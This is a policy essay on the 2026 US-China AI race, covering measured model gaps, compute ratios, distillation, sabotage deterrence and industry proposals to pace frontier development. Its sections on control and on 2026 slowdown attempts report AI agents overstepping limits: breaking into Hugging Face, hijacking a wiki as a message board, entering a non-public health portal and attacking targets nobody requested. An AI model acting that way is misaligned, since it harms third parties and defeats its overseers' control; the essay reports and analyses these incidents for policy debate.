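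Other parts of the case are now weaker. Transformer contrasted the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. DeepSeek has since raised more than either sum in a single round, and Moonshot's newest model is only about three months behind the leading closed models. Several Chinese chief executives have also said that they want to build AGI. American companies still spend far more, but Chinese developers' smaller budgets are no longer good evidence that they are not trying to build AGI.

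A supporter of the race argument can also reply that China's intentions matter less than its position. If American developers paused for a year, Moonshot could overtake them even if it were only trying to sell a better product. This is a reasonable worry about a unilateral pause, but a less convincing objection to a modest safety law. Chinese developers might also advance more slowly if they had fewer American models to learn from.

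In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China was not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public," as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They warn that China may feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. American export controls, which rested partly on the belief in a race, have already given China a stronger reason to fund its own chip industry.

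### What China said and did in 2026

In September, Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who speaks for the Chinese state, criticized Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for wanting to preserve America's lead over China during any slowdown. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. The article appeared in the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party.

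In the same article, Xin Qiang, an expert on America at Fudan University, argued that a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder to build common rules. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, said the United States would not be able to hold back China's progress. Both were speaking for themselves rather than for the government, but the newspaper's decision to print their views suggests that the authorities are comfortable with them. Their arguments also serve China's interests, since a country that is behind gains from persuading the leading country to stop competing.

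Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, is a much better guide to official thinking than the Global Times. In November it published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it weakens the claim that Chinese leaders regard AI as just another general-purpose technology, like electricity. If they do take superintelligence seriously, they might become more willing to negotiate limits on it, or more determined to build it first.

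On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Because this is official policy, it is better evidence of the government's position than an essay, but the law is not yet written, so its strictness is unknown.

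On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but would let foreigners keep using them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

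These rules would let China protect some of its AI as a strategic asset while still letting its open-weight models spread. This resembles Sacks's idea of winning, with Chinese technology instead of American. It is evidence of serious competition for markets and influence, but only weak evidence about whether China is racing to superintelligence.

### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival before. The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about its missile production. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap." In September 1961, after the first spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut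 their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had four, and the United States already had dozens.

The Air Force, which stood to operate most of the new American missiles, had given some of the highest estimates. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to the technology industry's lobbying today. In both cases, people with privileged access to information also had an interest in making the threat look large.

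The build-up continued after the estimate was corrected. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, as well as submarines carrying hundreds more. The Soviet Union, publicly exposed as the weaker side, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference. It then built intercontinental missiles until it passed the American total around 1970. The mistaken belief in a gap thus helped to start the race that politicians had warned about.

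The comparison with AI has limits. Americans were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but anyone can download and test Moonshot's models, which are close to the frontier. The dispute over AI is mostly about China's intentions, which satellites cannot photograph as they can missiles. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what a developer has built but not released. Both sides could therefore go on exaggerating or underestimating each other's progress for longer than they did in 1960.

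The U.S. government was the only buyer of its Cold War missiles, so it could have canceled many of them once it knew how few launchers the Soviet Union had. Today, private companies order most data centers for their own commercial reasons. A more accurate view of China would therefore remove an argument against regulation, but most of the spending would continue.

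## Is there one prize? Measured leads and the winner-take-all premise

Some Americans want to win the AI race because they think the win would be final. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons, and fears that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer the world. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei also thinks that a lead would let Chinese projects "militarily dominate democracies." He wants American companies to slow down, but by no more than the length of their lead over China.

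Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw a different conclusion from similar beliefs in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They accept that a state with the only superintelligence might dominate all the others, so they expect the others to sabotage any attempt to build one.

The case for winning depends on four premises:

1. A lead compounds, because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.
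2. The leader can keep its rivals from copying what it has.
3. The leader can turn better AI into economic and military power before its rivals catch up.
4. The leader keeps control of its own systems.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* criticizes the usual argument for leaving such premises unstated, beginning with the assumption that any AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who thought each of the four premises was 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of all four at 24 percent. A large enough prize might justify racing even at those odds, but only after counting the harm from racing in the other 76 percent of cases.

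### How far ahead American models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. It may make China look further behind than it is, since Alibaba keeps its largest models closed.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from when a closed model on the market first had the same score on a broad index to when the open model's weights became public. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. Moonshot had offered it to customers since October 23, and counting to that date instead would give 52 days. By December 3 no open-weight model had overtaken it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The measured gap is therefore smaller just after a Chinese release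 than just before the next one.

In June, Dborin (2026) forecast in *Prediction* when open-weight models would catch up on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. They had been catching up since 2024, and a straight line through the data put the gap at zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin doubted this forecast because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months throughout. On December 3, Raschka found a gap of 93 days, though on a different index.

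Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would take. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. The task length closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, which puts open models 4.4 months behind.

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, gives a larger figure for the leading laboratories in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, compared chips as well as models in Chivvis and Kahl's podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025).

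| What is compared | Date | American or closed-model lead |
|---|---|---|
| Score on one broad index (Raschka) | November to December 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Average of 18 tests (Dborin) | June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| Leading laboratories (Dan Wang) | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |
| Quality of chips (Kahl) | November 2025 | Probably years |

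A model's measured rank depends heavily on the choice of test. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, research tasks, harder reasoning and more private questions to its Intelligence Index. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁瑞峰, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the previous version to twelfth on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on public questions, so the private ones are probably a fairer test.

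The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a similar pattern when it tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. That evaluation is too old to measure the current lead, but it supports the view that broad indexes understate it.

The gap has also narrowed, widened and narrowed again. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from SCSP, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, tracks it on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 that November. A later comparison put Kimi K3 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. All these figures are based on publicly released models, so a company that uses a stronger model internally is further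 ahead than they indicate.

Measuring by compute gives the longest estimates of the American lead. A nine-to-one advantage is a little more than three doublings. If China's compute doubles every six months, the rate Gan assumed for frontier developers, China will reach today's American level in about 19 months. If it doubles once a year, that will take a little over three years. The gap in models can still be small because each extra chip adds less than the one before, American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and a follower can copy the leader.

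### What nine times the compute would buy

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published with the research group Forethought, argues that America's real advantage is its compute rather than its models' lead of a few months. It puts the ratio of US to Chinese compute at 9 to 1. Dan Wang says roughly 7 to 1, and Scott Alexander says 10 to 1 in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Kahl's figures imply 5 to 1 in November 2025 and 7 to 1 two months later. The ratio depends partly on whether one counts chips by location or by owner, and on how many smuggled chips China has.

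Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. That is close to the square root of 3.5, the same relation that Gan's model uses. It gives the American company these options, if its Chinese rival uses all of its own compute for research:

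| Research compute, as a multiple of the rival's | Research speed, as a multiple of the rival's | Compute left for safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.9 | None |
| 2 | 1.4 | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | 71% |

The company could therefore use most of its compute for safety and security and still keep pace. Parrack adds that pacing might reduce overall speed only slightly, because accidents also cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

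Compute also determines how many copies of an AI a country can run. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research, which leaves 0.5 for everything else. If the United States has 9 units and spends 0.5 to match China's research, it has 8.5 left, or 17 times what China has left. Parrack imagines using this surplus for AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. The calculation assumes that American companies together spend only 0.5 on research. If five competing companies each spent 0.5, the United States would have 6.5 units left, or 13 times what China has left.

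Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If the leading Chinese developer had a fifth of China's compute, an American company with 3.5 times as much as that developer would have 70 percent of the Chinese total, less than a national project that pooled all of it. The American company would still be ahead only if the leading Chinese developer already had more than 29 percent of China's compute. China has made no concerted effort to pool its chips so far, but an American slowdown might give it a reason to try.

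Export controls might also fail. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes Alexander's estimate that the American advantage could be anywhere between 30 to 1 and 1.7 to 1 depending on export policy, while safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training. By the square-root relation, a ratio of 1.7 would make research only 1.3 times as fast. An American politician who wanted to stay ahead should therefore worry much more about chip sales than about safety tests. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, takes a similar view in two scenarios for 2028. In one, America tightens its controls and keeps its compute advantage. In the other, it fails to act and Chinese companies catch up.

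China will eventually make better chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that this would take many years, because the most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet machines that only one Dutch company can build. It also predicted that the decisive period for AI would come in 2027 and 2028, while the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was still catching up. If AI develops more slowly than that, the American advantage in compute may have shrunk by the time the decisive period arrives.

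The remaining danger is that the United States loses its lead by accident. A government that believed it was six months ahead could slow down by four months and end up two months behind, because its real lead had been only two months. If the American company's research at full speed were still 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese company's, it could catch up in a little over two months. But that ratio applies only if both sides have equally capable AI. If the Chinese company's better models were already speeding up its research, catching up would take longer or might be impossible.

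tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, would rather ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Part of China's capability comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and would keep growing. Part comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and the use of American models in research, and would grow more slowly if American models did. AI Futures Project likewise argues that a slower American frontier would leave Chinese companies less to copy. The current gap therefore can't show how long an American slowdown could safely last.

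### Copying, theft and free downloads

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported 16 million exchanges in February and a larger campaign in June. According to SCSP, Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary programmer might make, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

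Chinese developers can reach American models through "transfer stations", businesses that forward a customer's questions and hide where they come from. The developers then train their own models on the answers. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of Anthropic releasing it. These figures come from Anthropic. A transfer station's customer may also just want to use Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

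Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right that it is standard, and American companies also use it. The stronger complaint concerns false accounts and broken terms of service.

It is harder to tell how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, since researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. Those papers show that China has the talent to innovate, but not how any particular company trained its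 model. American companies are now trying to block distillation. If they succeed and the gap then grows much faster than before, that would support Washington's explanation.

Some knowledge also flows from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Graylin gives the example of Cursor, a coding company that presented Composer 2 as its own advanced model when it had adapted Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

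A thief who copied a model's weights would get the whole model at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as such theft is possible, and cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that the companies are not on course to secure their systems against a state. Arbel and Tokson note at least one known breach of a major AI company, in which proprietary data was stolen, and think others may have gone undetected. But running a stolen model still takes chips, and Parrack estimates that if China had an exact copy of the best American model, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies.

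American companies also publish models that anyone in China can download. On December 1, Amazon published the weights of one called Ergo, and two days later Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed frontier. As long as American companies keep publishing models this close to the frontier, the American lead in models cannot grow much beyond six months, even if every Chinese laboratory stops making progress.

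### Many markets and several contests

In a winner-take-all market, the leading company keeps its customers because they would lose something by leaving. Arbel and Tokson see little of this lock-in in AI, because a chatbot, unlike a social network, works just as well if nobody else uses it. Graylin points out that the most popular model in Cursor changed almost every month in 2025, and that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese. Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the best American ones and cost about a tenth as much.

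However, usage is a poor guide to revenue, because a model that costs a tenth as much needs ten times the use to bring in the same amount. Anthropic still receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the threat of interchangeable models as a fear about the future. Leading clearly brings in revenue, but a typical model loses half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks, so a developer has to win again with each new model to keep earning it.

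Kahl's Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* extends the argument to countries. The United States and China compete over the best models, over chips and data centers, over whose technology the rest of the world uses, and over putting AI into factories, vehicles and weapons. An advantage in one area does not automatically bring an advantage in another. American companies might keep selling the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology abroad and lead in putting AI into machines. Kahl calls this outcome an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" and thinks it more plausible than a decisive victory for either side.

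Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* lists several races, including one to use AI in national security and a race to the bottom. Kahl told Chivvis that the United States led at the frontier, but that nearly all the other races were much closer or had China ahead. Kahl still worries that Chinese models, if they spread everywhere, could carry the Communist Party's values into other countries. On this view, a lead is worth pursuing, but the United States should also negotiate with China about shared dangers, since neither country will eliminate the other.

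Klaassen and McDonald (*America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Stimson Center, 2026) think that the country that uses AI most widely will win. In their view, a model close to the frontier is good enough for most factories, hospitals and banks, so using it widely yields more than making it slightly more capable would. They report that China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and that its electricity demand grew by roughly 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with about 130 in the United States. In a 2025 survey, 72 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. They argue for independent testing and protection for workers because people who distrust AI will resist using it.

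Much of this evidence concerns industry in general. China was buying robots and building power plants in large numbers before language models were useful, and could have continued to do so without them. Trust in AI also does not guarantee good results from it. Klaassen and McDonald show that China would be well placed to use advanced AI, but not that it is already getting more out of it.

Graylin applies the comparison to armed forces. Accrediting a model for the most sensitive American military work can take more than 12 months, and planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a 20-month-old version of Claude. A three-month lead doesn't help an army that waits a year for its models. Graylin believes that Chinese agencies have shorter delays, which would let China field the newer system even if its laboratories were behind.

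Bauschard asks what people mean by a lead. A higher place on a leaderboard isn't enough to build a drone, which also needs minerals, factories, trained soldiers and transport. The lead would matter if, for instance, one country could attack power grids and weapons systems in a way the other could neither detect nor repair. People who warn about Chinese leadership in AI should be able to say which specific difference in capability they fear.

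Nuclear weapons also limit what a lead in AI could achieve. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's are not connected to networks, so even a brilliant cyberattack might leave them working. A country with superior AI could not safely dictate terms to a rival that could still destroy its cities. To have a decisive strategic advantage, it would need to find and disable nearly all of those weapons, or intercept them.

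### Why three months might still be enough

The best reply to these critics is that they assume people will still have to adopt AI one industry at a time. If AI could do the work of the best researchers, engineers and generals, a country could use the same system to design its robots, plan its factories and speed up its military testing. Kahl's separate contests would then depend much more on the contest to build the most capable AI.

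Automated research could also make a lag of the same number of months matter far more. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a developer spends about 15 months on the first half of the capability scale. Suppose a rival follows the same path three months later. Six months into the takeoff, the leader is ahead by about 6 percent of the scale, but when the leader finishes, the rival is about halfway.

If a rival is three months behind, the leader has to do something irreversible in that time. Three months might be long enough to break into the rival's computers or corrupt its training runs. It is probably too short to build a large fleet of drones, unless AI speeds up factories as much as it speeds up research. A short lead is therefore most dangerous where a country can act through software alone.

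Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement will be so explosive. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, and AI companies have needed many times more compute for each steady improvement in their models. Even a system that wrote perfect research code would have to wait for chips and electricity. If progress became gradual again, the follower would enter the same cycle and catch up. But this argument partly favors the United States, because if chips are the bottleneck, the country with nine times as many of them will speed up most.

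The evidence has shifted since Arbel and Tokson wrote in the spring. *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September, Jean-Stanislas Denain of the research group Epoch AI did not think the figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic were strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. The figure he found most striking was that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on the company's coding agent every month. That could mean that the agent was very useful, or that researchers had switched to it from ChatGPT.

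Two months later, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict text. METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. 祁瑞峰 suspects that self-improvement is already one reason American models have pulled ahead again.

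This makes a compounding lead more plausible than it was when most of the critics wrote. It doesn't yet show that the leader would pull away, because the same techniques could spread to Chinese companies as reasoning models did. That may depend on whether American companies keep their best research systems private, since rivals can distill a model that is on sale much more easily than they can learn from one that only its maker can use.

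### Whether the winner would control its AI

The race argument assumes that AI will do what its owner wants. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that it will obey the state that built it. The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and he fears military domination only if the Chinese projects avoid those risks.

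American companies' own record is a reason to doubt that confidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a non-public Australian portal for health statistics, according to Parrack. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. OpenAI was one of the leading developers, and these agents were far weaker than a superintelligence.

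Aschenbrenner would use part of a lead to work on safety, and warns that a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution. But the rapid compounding of a lead that would make coming first decisive would also make control hardest to keep, because people would have less time to check each new system before it helped build the next.

The fear of losing the race is better founded than the hope of winning it. Fearing a Chinese victory requires believing that China could control its AI, but not that the United States could control its own. If neither country could, it would hardly matter which built it first, and racing would only bring the disaster sooner. Arbel and Tokson call building superintelligence before anyone can make it safe "collective suicide with extra steps."

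### Why a rival might threaten sabotage

If China's leaders believed the case for winning, they would also believe that an American victory could end their independence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no nuclear-armed state would wait for that to happen. It could spy on the American project, then secretly damage its training runs, attack the power supply of its data centers and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers themselves. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

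A simple calculation shows why a larger lead makes sabotage more attractive. Let p be the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, L the rival's loss if that happens, and s the chance that sabotage prevents it. Sabotage is worthwhile if

p · s · L > c

where c is its cost, including the risk of retaliation. With p at 30 percent, s at 50 percent and L at 100, the rival would accept any cost below 15. If p rose to 60 percent, it would accept any cost below 30. A threat costs less than an attack, and if the leader believes it and slows down, the rival never has to carry it out.

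The threat of attack may not be believable. AI progress has no obvious moment that would justify an attack, and a rival might not learn of a breakthrough inside a private laboratory until it was too late. Companies can spread their work across many data centers, and destroying one might delay them by only a few months. Each side could also mistake its own ordinary outages for sabotage and retaliate.

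China has another option in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A blockade would hurt both China and the United States, but American companies buy far more of those chips. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research division of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed US companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act.

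A rival that can buy, copy or download a nearly equal model has less reason to take such risks. Leaks and open releases therefore weaken the case for racing and may also make an attack less likely, but terrorists and criminals can download the same models. A country that tried to stop every leak would protect its lead but also give its rival a stronger reason to act before that lead became permanent.

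## Attempts in 2026 to slow down together

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without authorization. In September, the heads of several American frontier developers said publicly that they wanted to slow down together. They then had to work out whether the law allowed them to agree on a pace, and how each would know that the others were keeping to it.

### What Amodei proposed

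On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a post. It had 172 million views by the time Mok (2026) recounted the episode in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the whole industry to slow down.

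Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The attack is good evidence that agents can misbehave together, but the timeline is Amodei's own guess.

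He saw little value in calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Using them to learn about the dangers of stronger AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have enough of these abilities to be worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model, too, delay helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime.

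By pacing, Amodei means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

| Step | Who has to agree | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company by itself | Give outsiders such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents |
| Democratic coordination | Companies and governments in democracies | Set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress |
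| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Cooperate as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance |

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Embedded evaluators could make a later promise to slow down believable, though they do not themselves slow a company down.

### The dilemma over China

China is the hardest part of the plan. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China about safety while "holding the line on export controls," as he put it in November. The controls would preserve some of the American lead if the talks failed, but they also give Beijing a reason to see an invitation to slow down as another way of keeping China behind.

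Amodei would slow American companies by no more than their lead over China, which is two to nine months by most measurements. An agreement among democracies would therefore fall short of the year or two he wants, unless China also slowed down or America's larger supply of chips let its companies slow down further without losing their lead. The plan probably needs the third step, though it may be the hardest to achieve.

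China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attribute this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. Singer thinks the position could change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The November essay in the Communist Party's theory journal about loss of control fits that prediction.

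The American critic Shultz (2026) also objected to Amodei's stance. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, and notes that he had just described himself on television as having "a hawkish position on China." Chinese officials and Shultz have a point about the proposed bargain. China would slow its AI development somewhat and still be unable to buy the best chips. It would gain only safety, which its leaders would value only if they already believed in the danger.

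### Why agreement came easily

Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry should pace frontier AI development, and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed. However, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*).

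Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter calling for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Someone could support having these tools without wanting to slow development yet.

Some of the executives also had commercial reasons to agree. Anthropic rents data-center capacity from Musk's company. Musk's models were behind Anthropic's, and a slowdown at the frontier gives trailing companies time to catch up. Huang, by contrast, sells chips to nearly all of them and would probably sell fewer if they did less research. None of this shows that anyone was insincere, but agreeing committed the executives to little, because nobody had to name a limit. Three days after the essay, Leicht pointed out that the industry had not agreed on what paced development would mean.

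### Objections from Washington and elsewhere

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied that companies were already free to slow down. OpenAI had done so in August, when it paused part of its work on Astra. But a company that slows down alone takes on all of the disadvantage and removes only part of the danger. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Sacks's reply applies most strongly to executives who say the danger is extreme, since they could do something about it without anyone's permission.

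President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson put the lead over China first. Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice that lead. That depends largely on whether American companies can use their advantage in chips to keep up while doing more safety work. Trump's objection is strongest against an open-ended slowdown that China ignores, and less persuasive against embedded evaluators, who take up little time or compute.

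Karpf accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, and calls today's contest for customers and investors a recipe for the worst outcomes. So he does not want the company winning that contest to decide how fast everyone should go. Anthropic also says it wants government to act, and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Karpf and Anthropic therefore disagree less about whether to regulate than about how much influence Anthropic should have over the rules.

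Other critics think the plan protects established companies. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. Economic theory gives this suspicion some support. In Tullock's contest, firms that all cut their spending together keep the same chances of winning and earn more. Companies that feared catastrophe might therefore propose the same agreement as companies that only wanted higher profits.

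A rule's design is a better guide to its effect on competition than its supporters' motives. If a rule limits only the most capable models, it restrains the leader first and lets smaller companies catch up. If it requires every developer to pay for expensive audits, it protects the companies that can afford them. A ban on publishing weights would hurt companies such as Moonshot and Meta more than Anthropic, which doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models. The ban might still be justified if open-weight models became dangerous enough.

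### The competition-law obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that slows down on its own does not violate it. But if Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other to improve their models more slowly, a court might treat them like two carmakers that had agreed not to bring out better cars.

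Amodei wrote in his essay that companies would need a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company in a federal court in California, seeking an injunction and triple damages. The alleged victims are people who pay for AI subscriptions and would have to wait longer for better models, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

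The plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. Relying on public statements in this way gives executives a reason to say less in public about how they plan to slow down, but the public can't hold them to promises it doesn't know about.

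The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and it may not need to. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that this would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be harmful. Under that precedent, companies would struggle to defend an agreement on pace by arguing that racing is dangerous.

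The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement and that it harmed subscribers. Several executives may have praised the same essay without agreeing to anything. The companies' best evidence against harm would be that they kept improving their products as fast as before, although that would embarrass them outside court.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce competition law, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the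 AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" but also suggested how companies could hold safety talks in the meantime.

Wanting both is consistent, since an exemption could cover the period before Congress passes a law. The breadth of the exemption matters more. A narrow exemption might let companies discuss how to contain a dangerous model, while a broad one might also let them agree on release dates, a permission that would be much easier to abuse.

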